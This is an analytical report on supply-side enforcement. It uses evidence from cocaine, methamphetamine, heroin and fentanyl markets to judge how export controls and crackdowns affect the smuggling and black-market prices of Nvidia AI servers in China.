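In the 1990s, a model from RAND, a US policy research organisation, started a political fight over whether extra spending on interdiction was worthwhile. *Controlling Cocaine* (Rydell and Everingham, 1994) used the model to estimate how much more a government would have to spend on each of four programmes to cut cocaine use by 1 percent of a year's consumption, adding up the reductions over 15 years. It also estimated how much each extra dollar would save by reducing crime and lost work.

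| Programme | Extra spending for a 1 percent cut | Saved per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|
| Source-country control | $783 million | $0.15 |
| Interdiction | $366 million | $0.32 |
| Domestic enforcement | $246 million | $0.52 |
| Treatment of heavy users | $34 million | $7.46 |

In the calculation behind the enforcement figures, an extra $246 million of domestic enforcement costs dealers about $750 million in lost drugs, lost assets and compensation for prison. That is 2 percent of the $37.6 billion that users spend on cocaine, so the price rises by 2 percent. With an assumed price elasticity of demand of −0.5, use falls by 1 percent.

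Treatment reduces consumption in the model without any change in price. At $1,740 each, $34 million buys about 19,500 treatments. Most patients stop using while they are in treatment, which cuts consumption by 0.6 tons of cocaine, and the 13 percent who don't go back to heavy use cut it by another 2.4 tons over the following years. The total of 3 tons is 1 percent of the 300 tons Americans were using annually. *Enforcement or Treatment?* (Rydell, Caulkins and Everingham, 1996), a journal version of the model, also put treatment far ahead of enforcement.

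Crane, Rivolo and Comfort (1997), at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), set out to rebut RAND with price data. They sorted the Drug Enforcement Administration's records of undercover purchases by date, divided them into batches of 100, and took the median price per pure gram in each. The price fell along a smooth exponential curve from 1983 to 1989, then stayed above that curve after the first Bush administration expanded interdiction in 1989. IDA extended the curve to $35 a gram, compared that with the actual price of $55, and credited the difference to interdiction.

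The study rounded that gap to 60 percent, which implies a 30 percent drop in cocaine use at an elasticity of −0.5. Interdiction cost $1–2 billion a year, so each 1 percent cut in use cost between $33 million and $67 million. IDA gave the range as $30–60 million, about one-twelfth to one-sixth of the cost in RAND's model.

Each side of the budget debate now had an estimate to cite. In 1995 the head of the White House drug policy office cited RAND's findings to Congress in support of treatment. The following year a House subcommittee held a hearing on IDA's findings and, in the hearing's title, accused the White House of suppressing them. The drug policy office then asked a committee of the National Academies to assess both studies.

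The resulting report, the National Research Council's *Assessment of Two Cost-Effectiveness Studies on Cocaine Control Policy* (1999), found neither study good enough to base policy on. It was harder on IDA, for several reasons:

- Undercover agents don't buy a random sample of cocaine. IDA also mixed purchases of less than a gram with purchases of more than 30 grams, although a pure gram costs nearly four times as much at retail. If agents happened to make more small purchases one month, the index would rise without any dealer changing a price.
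- IDA matched short price rises to eight "major" interdiction operations but never explained what made an operation major. The committee asked at a classified briefing in December 1998 and still got no answer. If IDA had picked the operations because prices rose afterwards, the match would mean nothing.
- Other events could explain the break in 1989, above all the Colombian government's destruction of the Medellín cartel.
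- Nobody knows why the price was falling before 1989, so there is no reason to think it would have kept falling to $35.

IDA's arithmetic has another problem, which matters more for chips. It divides the supposed effect of all interdiction by the whole interdiction budget, then uses that average as the price of an additional 1 percent cut. RAND was estimating the marginal cost. Even if IDA had been right about the 60 percent, Congress could not have learned from its figure what the next $60 million would buy.

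The National Academies committee found that plausible changes to the RAND study's assumptions could change its numbers and reverse its main conclusions. Caulkins, Chiesa and Everingham (2000), in *Response to the National Research Council's Assessment of RAND's "Controlling Cocaine" Study*, rejected most of the criticism. They conceded, however, that the evidence on how well treatment works may be too thin to support a model, and that price increases at the border may not affect street prices in the way RAND assumed.

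The second concession could matter a lot for interdiction, because RAND used the additive model. If the border price is a fifth of the street price, the multiplicative model gives an effect about five times larger, which would cut RAND's $366 million to roughly $73 million, not far above IDA's range. Treatment would still cost about half as much. This rough adjustment leaves the rest of RAND's model unchanged, but it suggests that much of the disagreement could come from one assumption that price data haven't settled.

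### Record seizures and record supply

The recent pattern is much like the earlier one, but on a larger scale. Murphy (2026) reports in *Global trade in cocaine, methamphetamine is booming, UN drug report shows* that producers made about 4,100 tons of pure cocaine in 2024, four times as much as a decade earlier. Seizures reached a record 2,275 tons in 2023, against production of 3,708 tons, according to UN figures published on ReliefWeb. Yet the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) estimates that the amount left for users may have quadrupled between 2015 and 2024. Purity is rising and prices are falling in many markets, according to Zohar's summary of the UN's findings in *Cocaine and methamphetamine trade hits record highs*.

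The 2023 figures imply that officials seized 61 percent of the cocaine produced. That is surely too high, because the production figure counts only pure cocaine and seized loads are often diluted. Even at that rate, traffickers would have to ship about 2.6 kilograms for each one delivered, and at $1,500 a kilogram the lost goods would add only about $2,350 (1,500 × 0.61/0.39) to a landed price of $15,000. Prices can fall despite seizures on that scale because traffickers can replace the lost cocaine so cheaply.

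The European Union Drugs Agency's *Cocaine* (2026) also describes the supply as resilient. Recent American evidence is thinner. Colombia One's *New UN Report Warns about Coca Cultivation in Colombia* cites Drug Enforcement Administration reports that the flow into the United States remains steady and large, but it gives no price series to compare with the older ones.

The UN's production estimates stop at 2024, so they can't show whether US military strikes on suspected drug boats, which began in September 2025, have affected the market. *InSight Crime's 2025 Cocaine Seizure Round-Up* (Cavalari, Manjarrés and colleagues, 2026) reports that seizures in 2025 pointed to growing markets in Asia and Oceania, but seizure data can't isolate the effect of the strikes. A price rise in the months after the strikes wouldn't establish that they had an effect either. The IDA study inferred an effect from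 similar price rises, most of which were gone within about a year.

### The prediction for chips

If the market for smuggled chips resembles a mature drug market, the ban itself should have a much larger effect than each later addition to enforcement. Most of the effect would have come when Nvidia and the server makers stopped selling their best chips to China openly, which pushed buyers into a trade with false paperwork, long chains of brokers and contracts that courts may not enforce. More investigators or longer sentences would then change the price in China only slightly. Licensing a strong chip for sale to China would therefore reduce the ban's effect far more than cutting BIS's budget would.

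Testing this with chip prices runs into the same problem IDA had. Smuggled servers became much more expensive in early 2026, but a crackdown on smuggling coincided with soaring demand, so the price increase doesn't measure the crackdown's effect. Steady prices after a wave of arrests would be evidence about the effect of the arrests, but little evidence about the effect of the ban.

The earlier estimates for a B300 server imply that doubling both the 2 percent loss rate and the risk of prison would add roughly $14,200 ($11,700 for lost servers and $2,500 for risk compensation), or 2.6 percent of the US price. This fits the drug record, in which more enforcement has done little to raise prices.

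The next doublings don't fit that pattern. Raising the loss rate from 4 to 8 percent adds about 5 percent to the US drug price, from 8 to 16 percent adds 12 percent, and from 16 to 32 percent adds 32 percent. Each doubling of the loss rate for smuggled servers could therefore have more effect than the last, provided that officials can reach those rates and smugglers' margins are thin enough for the losses to matter. At the 50 percent premium reported in July 2025, a 32 percent loss rate would have wiped out nearly all of the profit. Smugglers could easily have covered the same losses if servers sold for five to six times the US price, as Ferreira reported in November 2026.

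## What happened when drug supply was cut suddenly

Drug prices fell over decades of growing enforcement, but occasionally a drug suddenly became scarce and its price doubled or tripled. Most of these shortages ended within two years. They are still the best evidence that governments can make an illegal good hard to get, and the sharpest ones in the United States began with action against legal chemical companies.

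### Equilibrium and shock

The risks and prices model describes a drug market in equilibrium, where neither buyers nor sellers have a reason to change what they are doing. In a supply shock, a large part of the supply disappears faster than sellers can replace it, and the price rises until buyers cut their purchases by the amount lost.

How far the price rises depends on the price elasticity of demand. If the elasticity stays constant, which is a convenient assumption for large changes, the price is multiplied by the remaining share of supply raised to the power of 1 ÷ elasticity. With an elasticity of −0.5, losing a quarter of the supply multiplies the price by 0.75⁻², or about 1.8, and losing half multiplies it by four.

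After a sudden cut in supply, the price is far above what sellers need to cover their costs and risks. The extra profit attracts new suppliers, and the price falls as they arrive. According to Caulkins and Reuter, it usually returns to its old level within a year or two.

Annual averages obscure much of the price increase during a sudden shortage. Cocaine prices in the United States rose by 50 to 100 percent at the peak of the 1989–90 shortage, which lasted about 18 months, but the annual average rose by only 24 percent, from $190 to $235 per pure gram.

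Caulkins and Reuter write that a government could cause a supply shock by removing a large share of the suppliers at one level of the trade all at once, or by taking away a method that every supplier relies on. They know of no clear case in which mass arrests of dealers caused such a shock. An American city of a million people has about 3,300 people selling cocaine, and police consider a few hundred arrests a big crackdown. Arrests seem to work better when the supply depends on very few people. LSD became scarce in the United States around 2001, apparently because a few key producers had gone to prison.

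### Methamphetamine and the companies behind it

Methamphetamine is the drug case that most resembles chips, because the illegal trade depended on a few lawful producers that governments could reach. The drug is usually made from one of two precursor chemicals, ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are the active ingredients in many cold medicines. Making either one takes a large industrial plant, and nine factories produced most of the world's supply in 2004, according to *Parental Substance Use and Foster Care* (Cunningham and Finlay, 2012).

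A US law passed in 1988 made wholesalers keep records of ephedrine and report imports and exports, but it exempted tablets. Within a month, agents raiding an illegal laboratory found ephedrine tablets for the first time, according to the Drug Enforcement Administration's *Methamphetamine Situation in the United States*. Tablet makers and mail-order firms then supplied the laboratories for years.

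Between May and December 1995, the DEA seized more than 25 metric tons of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine from three of these companies. One company had bought about 191 tons between January 1994 and the end of May 1995, according to its records, or about 11 tons a month. The DEA's seizures from all three therefore equaled little more than two months of that one company's purchases. Losing the companies as suppliers probably hurt the laboratories more than losing the 25 tons.

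In *The War on Drugs*, Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) measured the effects of a sudden cut in the methamphetamine supply. The price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90 percent to 20 percent. Hospital admissions involving amphetamines fell by half, treatment admissions by 35 percent, and use among people under arrest by 55 percent. These declines are reasonably close to the 42 percent fall in use that the usual assumed demand elasticity of −0.5 predicts when the price triples (1 − 3^−0.5). They found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

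The price returned to its original level within four months. Purity and hospital admissions were approaching their old levels after eighteen months.

To study whether parents' methamphetamine use puts children in foster care, Cunningham and Finlay needed precise national dates for the shortage. They fitted a trend to monthly prices and counted the consecutive months that clearly deviated from it. By this method, the shortage lasted six months, from September 1995 to February 1996. They suggest that Dobkin and Nicosia found a shorter shortage because producers in California, the state Dobkin and Nicosia studied, were more sophisticated and probably adapted faster. Heroin and cocaine prices did not move in the same way, so the cause of the price spike was specific to methamphetamine.

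Price data can't separate the effect of the seizures from that of a new law requiring distributors of ephedrine tablets to register with the DEA, because the law came into force in August 1995, in the middle of the seizures.

The shortage ended because producers switched from ephedrine to pseudoephedrine. In 1994, investigators identified ephedrine as the source material in 79 percent of the methamphetamine laboratories they seized and pseudoephedrine in 2 percent. By 1996, pseudoephedrine was the main precursor in almost half. Some of the pseudoephedrine supply had existed before the shock. The Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Drug Makers Buying Up Sinus Pills From Stores* describes a family in Rialto, California, whose three shops sold about 82,000 pounds (37 metric tons) of pseudoephedrine between August 1994 and June 1995.

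Congress extended the controls to most pseudoephedrine products at the end of 1997. That caused a smaller price rise, but it lasted about twelve months. Small packs of cold medicine were still exempt, so producers turned to those.

### Wholesalers and pharmacies

Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states limited how much cold medicine a customer could buy, and most also required identification. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, estimated the effect by comparing states that acted at different times. The laws cut the number of methamphetamine labs by 36 percent and domestic production by about 25 percent. But the purity-adjusted price didn't rise, and the rate of positive drug tests didn't change. Users evidently got methamphetamine from elsewhere, and the DEA reported more imports from Mexico around that time.

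*The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets* (Giommoni, 2024) reviews twelve studies by a group under James Cunningham (not the Cunningham who studied foster care), and the same contrast between wholesale and retail controls appears there. Three federal rules aimed at wholesalers, in 1989, 1995 and 1997, preceded large falls in methamphetamine purity and hospital admissions. Four federal rules on retail sales had little or no effect.

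The most dramatic result in the review came from closing one company. In March 2007 Mexican authorities brought a case against Zhenli Ye Gon, head of the pharmaceutical firm Unimed Pharm Chem, on suspicion of illegally importing pseudoephedrine. They seized more than $200 million in cash and closed the firm. Admissions to treatment for methamphetamine then fell by 48 percent in Texas and 56 percent in Mexico. When Mexico banned ephedrine and pseudoephedrine almost completely the following year, admissions fell by only 15 percent in Mexico and not at all in Texas. The ban may have had a smaller effect because little supply was left to cut.

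Giommoni thinks these studies are valuable but not yet fully convincing. They sometimes date the start of an effect too early, don't explain why similar rules had very different results, and don't sufficiently account for other events that could have affected the market.

Mexican producers eventually found another recipe, which uses a chemical called P2P. It yields an equal mixture of methamphetamine's potent form and its weaker mirror image, so producers need an extra step to purify it. *Mexico's precursor chemical controls*, by Cunningham, Maxwell and colleagues, examined whether the restrictions led to weaker methamphetamine in the United States. According to Giommoni, it found that the potent form became less common in drug samples and the weaker forms more common. The U.S. Department of Justice reports that Mexican production fell in 2007 and 2008, then surged as producers got round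 the controls. The shock to the drug's strength lasted for years, much longer than the shock to production.

### Australia's heroin shortage

In early 2001 heroin became very hard to find in Australia. The price per pure gram at least tripled, and within three months overdoses had fallen by as much as 80 percent. The annual figures, collected by Moore and colleagues and reprinted by Caulkins and Reuter, show that the price was slow to come down:

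| Year | Price per pure gram |
|---|---|
| 2000 | $750 |
| 2001 | $2,250 |
| 2002 | $1,500 |
| 2003 | $1,500 |

The case for crediting enforcement rests on a smuggling organisation that supplied both Australia and Canada. Officers seized 126 kilograms of its heroin at Bangkok airport in January 2000 and about 100 kilograms in Vancouver in September. Nobody claims that the first seizure affected either country, and researchers found no change in Vancouver's heroin market in the 30 days after the second. But Canadian police traced the Vancouver load to a front company in Fiji, and in October police dismantled the company and seized 357 kilograms. According to an Australian Federal Police account, the operation removed some very important smugglers and exposed how they hid the drug and what lawful cargo they hid it in.

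If that explanation is right, the seizures mattered because they led investigators to the organisation, which fits the American experience with chemical companies. Caulkins and Reuter consider interdiction the most plausible cause, citing a 2005 study that Reuter co-wrote. Others disagree, including Alex Wodak, whom they cite. *Analysis of the UK Government's 10-Year Drugs Strategy* lists the Australian shortage among several temporary reductions in supply with no clear cause. The price was still double its old level two years later, so "temporary" is a little strong, but the doubt about the cause is fair.

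Dobkin and colleagues attribute the shortage in passing to the Taliban's ban on growing opium poppies in Afghanistan. This is unlikely, because most of Australia's heroin came from Southeast Asia and the shortage began before the spring of 2001, when the first harvest lost to the ban was due.

### Colombian cocaine and violence in Mexico

Around 2006, the Colombian government shifted from spraying coca fields to seizing cocaine and destroying laboratories. The supply of Colombian cocaine fell from 522 tons to 200 tons by 2009, according to *Scarcity without Leviathan*, a Cato Institute summary by researchers who studied the episode. In the United States, the price per pure gram rose 37 percent for purchases of two grams or less, from about $135 to about $185, and 70 percent for purchases of 10 to 50 grams, from $40 to $68.

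American cocaine use probably fell far less than the Colombian figures suggest. Supply from Colombia fell by 62 percent, but with a demand elasticity of −0.5, a 37 percent price increase would reduce use by only about 15 percent. Peruvian and Bolivian cocaine, stocks along the route, or errors in the Colombian estimates could account for the difference. Estimates of how much supply a government has removed at the source can therefore greatly overstate the shortage buyers experience.

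Castillo, Mejia and Restrepo mainly studied violence in *Scarcity without Leviathan*. They argue that scarcity raises prices, which gives armed groups more to fight over in a market where no court or police force protects anyone's share. To test this, they compared the monthly timing of cocaine seizures in Colombia with violence in Mexico. Seizures in Colombia depend on the success of particular operations there, so they are better evidence than price changes that Mexican cartels might have caused themselves.

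Violence in Mexico rose when seizures in Colombia made cocaine scarcer, and the effect was larger near the US border and in places where several cartels operated. *Scarcity without Leviathan* (2020) estimates that the fall in Colombian supply could explain 10 to 14 percent of the increase in violence between 2006 and 2009, which is a large share for a policy carried out in a different country.

The rise in US prices has a competing explanation. In December 2006 the United States began to control sodium permanganate, a chemical used to process cocaine. According to Giommoni's review, James Cunningham's group attributes a doubling of the price of cocaine and a 35 percent drop in its purity to that rule. The two explanations cover much the same years, and they cannot both account for the full rise in prices.

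The 1989–90 shortage is also hard to attribute to a single cause. It could have come from interdiction, the destruction of the Medellín cartel, or the 1989 controls on chemicals, after which Cunningham's group found a 36 percent price rise.

### The Taliban's opium bans

The Taliban have banned opium poppies twice. After the first ban, in July 2000, Afghan production fell 94 percent in a year, from about 3,300 tons to 185 tons, according to UNODC surveys. American-backed forces drove the Taliban from power at the end of 2001, and by the 2002 harvest production had returned to its old level.

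Caulkins and Reuter say that the ban appears to have affected prices in Europe, and they note a marked disruption in the purity of British heroin in 2003, two years after the missing harvest. Traffickers hold stocks of opium and heroin, which would explain why the effect came late and was far smaller than 94 percent. This is one of the few cases in which source control seems to have affected buyers in rich countries. Another is Turkey's opium ban of the early 1970s, which, together with the police breakup of the "French connection" smuggling network, contributed to a heroin shortage in the United States.

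The second ban, in April 2022, was even more complete. UNODC's surveys show production falling from 6,200 tons in 2022 to 333 tons in 2023, and it has stayed low since. Farmers who still had opium to sell profited as the price rose from around $100 a kilogram before the ban to about $730 in the first half of 2024.

Myanmar became the largest opium producer in 2023, but its output grew by only about 300 tons, which replaced roughly a twentieth of what Afghanistan had lost. Stocks made up for much more of the loss. UNODC estimated them at 13,200 tons at the end of 2022, or about two normal harvests. By 2025 there was still no general shortage of heroin in Europe.

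### Fentanyl after 2023

Deaths from synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, rose more than 25-fold in the United States over 15 years and peaked at 76,000 in 2023. By the end of 2024 the annual rate had fallen by more than a third. *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (Vangelov et al., 2026, in *Science*) argues that a major disruption in supply explains much of the fall, and that Chinese government action may have caused the disruption. Its co-authors include Caulkins and Reuter, who have long been sceptical about what enforcement can do.

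Fentanyl is a synthetic drug made from precursors that come largely from China. Bloomberg's *US Overdose Deaths Drop as Fentanyl Supply Weakens, Study Finds* (2026) describes tighter Chinese controls on these chemicals as the likely cause. The researchers could not observe the trade directly, so they combined US and Canadian government data with Reddit discussions. Mentions of fentanyl shortages on Reddit jumped in mid-2023, around when deaths began to fall.

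The comparison with Canada is the most persuasive part of the argument. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Canada relies more than the United States on public health measures, including supervised drug-use sites, but its death rate began to fall at about the same time as the American rate. Criminal groups in Canada also get their precursors from China. A cause outside both countries would explain this better than any change in American policing or treatment. The University of Maryland, where Vangelov and Reuter work, presents the result this way.

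Critics point to other possible causes. A writer for the Cato Institute calls the paper excellent but also credits safer patterns of drug use and wider access to naloxone, a medicine that reverses overdoses. Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* mentions the explanation that many of the people at highest risk had already died.

The Canadian comparison doesn't rule this out, because it could have happened in both countries at once. But neither naloxone nor earlier deaths would make fentanyl weaker, and Bloomberg reports that its potency fell as well as its availability. A supply shock therefore probably explains part of the decline in deaths, though how much is uncertain. The evidence linking the shock to Chinese controls is weaker than the evidence for the shock itself.

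### Why some shortages lasted longer

| Shock | What suppliers lost | Effect | How long it lasted | What ended or softened it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US methamphetamine, 1995 | Ephedrine from a few companies | Price tripled, purity fell from 90 to 20 percent | Price 4–6 months, purity about 18 months | Pseudoephedrine tablets |
| US methamphetamine, 1997 | Wholesale pseudoephedrine | Smaller price rise | About 12 months | Small packs of cold medicine |
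| Australian heroin, 2001 | Possibly one large smuggling organisation | Price tripled | Price still double in 2003 | Unclear |
| Colombian cocaine, 2006–09 | 62 percent of Colombian supply | US retail price up 37 percent | About three years or more | Possibly other countries' cocaine and stocks |
| Afghan opium, 2000 ban | 94 percent of a harvest | Some effect in Europe, mostly later | One harvest | Fall of the Taliban, stocks |
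| Afghan opium, 2022 ban | About 95 percent of the harvest | Farm price up about sevenfold | Harvests still low in 2025 | Stocks |
| North American fentanyl, 2023 | Probably Chinese precursors | Lower potency, deaths down by over a third | At least to the end of 2024 | Had not clearly ended by then |

The shock was large where many producers depended on a few suppliers and had no substitute. American methamphetamine makers were in that position for a few months in 1995. So were the Mexican producers who had relied on Ye Gon's firm. But the state limits on cold medicine hit thousands of small laboratories whose customers could buy imported methamphetamine, and the price didn't move.

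Caulkins and Reuter argue that in a mature market, the dealers who remain after a crackdown ask their own suppliers for more. When demand is growing very fast, those higher-level suppliers may have no spare capacity, since people usually learn the smuggling business from someone already in it. Removing a supplier then leaves a gap that others can't fill at once. Caulkins and Reuter present this as a deduction, because there is hardly any data on young drug markets.

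How long a shortage lasted depended on how quickly producers could work around it. Methamphetamine makers needed only a closely related chemical that was already on sale. The Mexican switch to P2P was harder because it produced a worse drug. Stocks can postpone a shortage, perhaps until new suppliers are ready. If the Afghan stocks run out before farmers elsewhere have planted enough poppies, the 2022 ban could still cause a serious heroin shortage.

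Even a brief shortage can have lasting effects. Some users enter treatment and don't go back to their earlier level of use, and young people who pass the usual age for starting during the shortage may never start. Caulkins and Reuter list four drug epidemics that stopped growing after a shock, including the American cocaine epidemic around 1990 and the Australian heroin epidemic in 2001. They don't claim that the shocks were the cause, because nobody knows how those epidemics would have developed without them.

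### What a shock to chip smuggling would look like

If chips follow the same pattern, shutting down a few of the companies that place the largest orders would cause a sharp shortage of smuggled servers until other companies took over the orders. This is an inference from drug markets, and nobody seems to have tested it on chips.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that three companies outside mainland China supply half of all smuggled servers, and the authorities close all three in one month. The effect on the price in China depends on how much buyers are willing to do without:

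| Price elasticity of demand | Price after losing half the supply |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 4 times the old price |
| −1 | 2 times |
| −1.5 | 1.6 times |

Nobody has a good estimate of this elasticity for smuggled chips. If new suppliers take six months to replace the lost half, Chinese buyers miss a quarter of a year's supply (½ × ½). They might catch up later, and they can keep using the servers they already own. But delay is one of the main aims of the chip controls, so a six-month chip shortage matters more than a temporary fall in drug use would.

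Chip smuggling seems to depend on few enough suppliers for a large shock to be possible. Brokers are plentiful, but few companies can meet the 128-server minimum that Caijing reported. Brokers are roughly like the pharmacy customers who buy cold medicine, and the companies that can order 128 servers are like the tablet manufacturers. The methamphetamine record suggests that closing one such company would do much more than arresting a hundred brokers.

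How long the shortage would last is less clear. Given the inspections and the money involved, replacing a large buyer could take longer than the few months methamphetamine makers needed. But smugglers could switch to the small shell companies that Grunewald and Aird modelled. These add a few thousand dollars to the cost of each chip, a small obstacle when servers sell at several times the US price. Servers already in warehouses in Hong Kong or Southeast Asia would also make the shortage less severe, as opium stocks did.

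Chip export rules can also leave gaps like the one that let traffickers use ephedrine tablets. Nvidia lawfully adapted its chips to fit such gaps in the US limits, producing the A800, H800 and H20, whereas in the drug case traffickers found the gap. Such a gap would shorten any shortage of smuggled servers, because some buyers would switch to chips the rules still allowed.

A sudden rise in chip prices would also give sellers more reason to break contracts agreed at the old price. Such breaches would be the closest equivalent in the chip trade to the violence in Mexico.

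Governments can't produce such a shock on demand. Caulkins and Reuter note that most drug market disruptions came from a lucky combination of events, only some of which officials controlled, and that no serious estimate exists of what it costs to cause a disruption. The server price rises of early 2026, when a crackdown coincided with soaring demand, probably also came from a mix of events that officials did and didn't control. But investigators can use company records for chips, which they can rarely do for cocaine. The DEA learned from its largest target's own records how much ephedrine the company had bought, and server makers keep order books too.

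## Prices of smuggled AI chips in China

Researchers can track cocaine prices using thousands of undercover purchases, but the only price data for smuggled AI chips are quotes that traders, mostly in Shenzhen and Hong Kong, have given reporters a few times a year. Quoted prices rose about fivefold over the past year. These figures are at least roughly comparable because most quotes since late 2025 have been for the same machine, Nvidia's eight-chip B300 server.

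### The price record from 2023 to 2026

The evidence for 2023 shows little more than that prices rose. Grunewald and Aird wrote in October 2023 that Nvidia prices in China had risen substantially and that some buyers expected to wait more than half a year, but they gave no figure for the premium.

The Decoder's *Banned Nvidia AI chips worth over $100 million shipped to China* describes a 2024 New York Times investigation in which a trader showed reporters evidence of a shipment of more than 2,000 advanced Nvidia chips for $103 million. That is at most $51,500 a chip, up to 47 percent more than the $35,000 Grunewald and Aird assumed for an H100, though the price may have included the servers around the chips. According to ARPU's *US Export Controls Fail to Stop Flow of Nvidia AI Chips*, in early 2025 a server with eight H200s cost around $250,000 in China, only a modest premium, and a Blackwell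 server cost more than $600,000. Wu and Olcott's figure of about 50 percent, for servers with B200 chips, is from July 2025.

The B300 price series starts a few months later. In the Reuters report *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at $1 million in China*, Pan, Mo and Chen (2026) cite four industry sources who put the Chinese price at about 4 million yuan in late 2025 and 7 million yuan by the end of April 2026. In June, Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (2026) relayed a Financial Times figure of more than 8 million yuan. In early August, the Chinese technology site Leiphone reported more than 12 million yuan in *B300半年涨三倍* ("B300 triples in half a year", 2026). By 9 November, the price was $2.8 million, according to Downing (2026) in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. In early December, Fang (2026) relayed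 a quote of $3 million from the South China Morning Post in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* ("Nvidia servers reportedly reach $3 million on China's black market").

The table converts yuan at 6.83 to the dollar up to June 2026 and at 6.7 afterwards, the rates Reuters and Caijing used. The last column is the break-even loss rate from the seizure formula, 1 − (US price ÷ Chinese price).

| Date | Price in China | In dollars | US price | Ratio | Break-even loss | Source |
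|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 (B200) | n/a | n/a | n/a | 1.5 | 33% | Wu and Olcott |
| Late 2025 | 4m yuan | $586,000 | $500,000 | 1.2 | 15% | Pan and colleagues |
| April 2026 | 7m yuan | $1.02m | $550,000 | 1.9 | 46% | Pan and colleagues |
| June 2026 | over 8m yuan | $1.17m | $550,000 | 2.1 | 53% | Tom's Hardware |
| Early August | over 12m yuan | $1.79m | $550,000 | 3.3 | 69% | Leiphone |
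| September | over 15m yuan | $2.24m | $550,000 | 4.1 | 75% | Caijing |
| 10 October | over 17m yuan | $2.54m | $550,000 | 4.6 | 78% | Caijing |
| 9 November | $2.8m | $2.8m | $550,000 | 5.1 | 80% | Downing |
| 26 November | up to $3.4m | $3.4m | $550,000 | 6.2 | 84% | Ferreira |
| 3 December | $3m | $3m | $550,000 | 5.5 | 82% | Fang |

The US price is less certain than it looks in the table. Reuters and Caijing both give $550,000 for 2026, but the Financial Times gives about $400,000, a figure also given in OODA Loop's *Nvidia’s banned AI chips double in price on China’s black market*. Ferreira's quotes of up to $3.4 million, at five to six times the US level, imply a US price of roughly $600,000. Some of the spread may come from different configurations. One contract Caijing saw specified a "3T" B300, apparently meaning three terabytes of memory, which has become expensive.

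The premium on smuggled servers in late 2025 depends on the US price used for comparison. It was 46 percent against $400,000, but there was none against $600,000. China's 13 percent VAT would also have raised the price of a lawful import from $500,000 to $565,000. If traders' quotes included tax, smuggled servers cost less than 4 percent more than that. In late 2026 the premium was large under any of these assumptions, because $3 million is five times even the $600,000 US price.

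Buyers also get less for their money than the ratio suggests. Nvidia told Reuters that it provides no service or support for diverted systems, so a Chinese company that pays $3 million gets a machine that Nvidia won't repair.

### What the premium implies about losses

At the 50 percent premium of July 2025, smugglers would break even on the chips if they lost a third of them. The actual share lost must be lower, because the premium also has to cover staff, freight, compensation for risk and any profit. Both the 2 percent loss that Grunewald and Aird assumed and a loss of 20 percent are below that limit. The premium therefore rules out very heavy seizures in mid-2025 but does not narrow the estimate further.

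By the same calculation, the $3 million price would allow losses of 82 percent, which isn't a believable seizure rate. To deliver 1,000 servers at that rate, smugglers would have to ship about 5,450 and lose 4,450. The lost servers would be worth about $2.4 billion at the US price, roughly the value of all the servers in the alleged Supermicro scheme. No government appears to have announced seizures near that scale.

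The price also changed too quickly for costs to explain it. Between early August and 10 October the quote rose by 5 million yuan, or about $750,000. The estimated cost of smuggling a B300 server was only about $315,000, even assuming that smugglers used shell companies and lost a third of all shipments.

Prices for later delivery are better evidence of whether smuggling costs set the price. On 8 September a supplier showed Caijing a contract for B300 servers at 10.3 million yuan each, tax included, with delivery in four to eight weeks. Servers already in Shenzhen cost more than 15 million yuan that month. The supplier still had to get the cheaper servers through a third country and past customs, and risked losing them on the way, while the servers in Shenzhen had already made the trip. If smuggling costs set the price, the servers still to be smuggled would probably not be nearly a third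 cheaper. Most of the difference is what buyers pay to avoid waiting.

Even 10.3 million yuan (about $1.5 million) is nearly three times the US price, so forward sellers also seem to expect a large profit. Some may never have intended to deliver at that price, since the contract's penalty for late delivery was only 5 percent.

The pay of the people who carry the servers supports the same conclusion. One man told Caijing that he had brought a B300 server from Japan in March and another in April. He had already been to prison for smuggling leopard cubs, so he knew the consequences of a conviction. He thought 10,000 yuan would be fair pay because a friend had told him the servers were worth 60,000 or 70,000 yuan each. He later learned that the two together were worth more than 10 million yuan. Carriers who don't know what the servers are worth can't demand much for the risk, so whoever controls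 the supply keeps more of the profit.

Economists call this income scarcity profit, meaning the amount by which the price exceeds the seller's total cost of delivery. It is the main difference between chip prices in late 2026 and cocaine prices in the risks and prices model, where competition among smugglers lowers the price to cost.

### Renting instead of buying

Rental prices are a useful check because renters find out immediately whether the chips exist and work. GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*, citing the Financial Times, reported that banned Nvidia chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States in 2024. By June 2026, a Financial Times survey found that rental prices in China matched or exceeded American ones. Tom's Hardware attributes the earlier discount to abundant smuggled supply, though weak Chinese demand could also have caused it.

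Pan and colleagues give one figure for rent in China, up to 190,000 yuan (about $27,800) a month for a B300 server on a one-year contract in April. For eight chips and 730 hours a month, that is $4.76 per chip-hour. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (The Next Web, 2026) cites B300 rents of $4.55 an hour in November 2025 and $7.72 at the end of October 2026 from Liquid Compute, a New York start-up that tracks the rental market. So a Chinese firm renting a B300 in April paid about as much as firms elsewhere, while one that bought a server paid nearly twice the US price.

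The contrast is much greater at later prices. At $7.72 an hour, a server running round the clock earns about $45,000 a month, so its owner recovers $550,000 in a year. A Chinese owner who paid 7 million yuan and charged 190,000 yuan a month needed about three years to recover the purchase price. An owner who paid $3 million and charged $7.19 an hour, the index price on 24 November, would need almost six years, not counting electricity, and by then the chips would be several generations old.

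Paying $3 million for a server to rent out would make sense only if server rents in China were several times the American level, and there are no reports of rents that high. Buyers may have other reasons to pay. Some want machines under their own control, some may fear that renting abroad will soon be impossible, and a speculator may pay 17 million yuan in the hope of selling at 20 million. Very few people may also have actually paid $3 million. The actual cost of computing power for a Chinese company rose far less than the price of a smuggled server.

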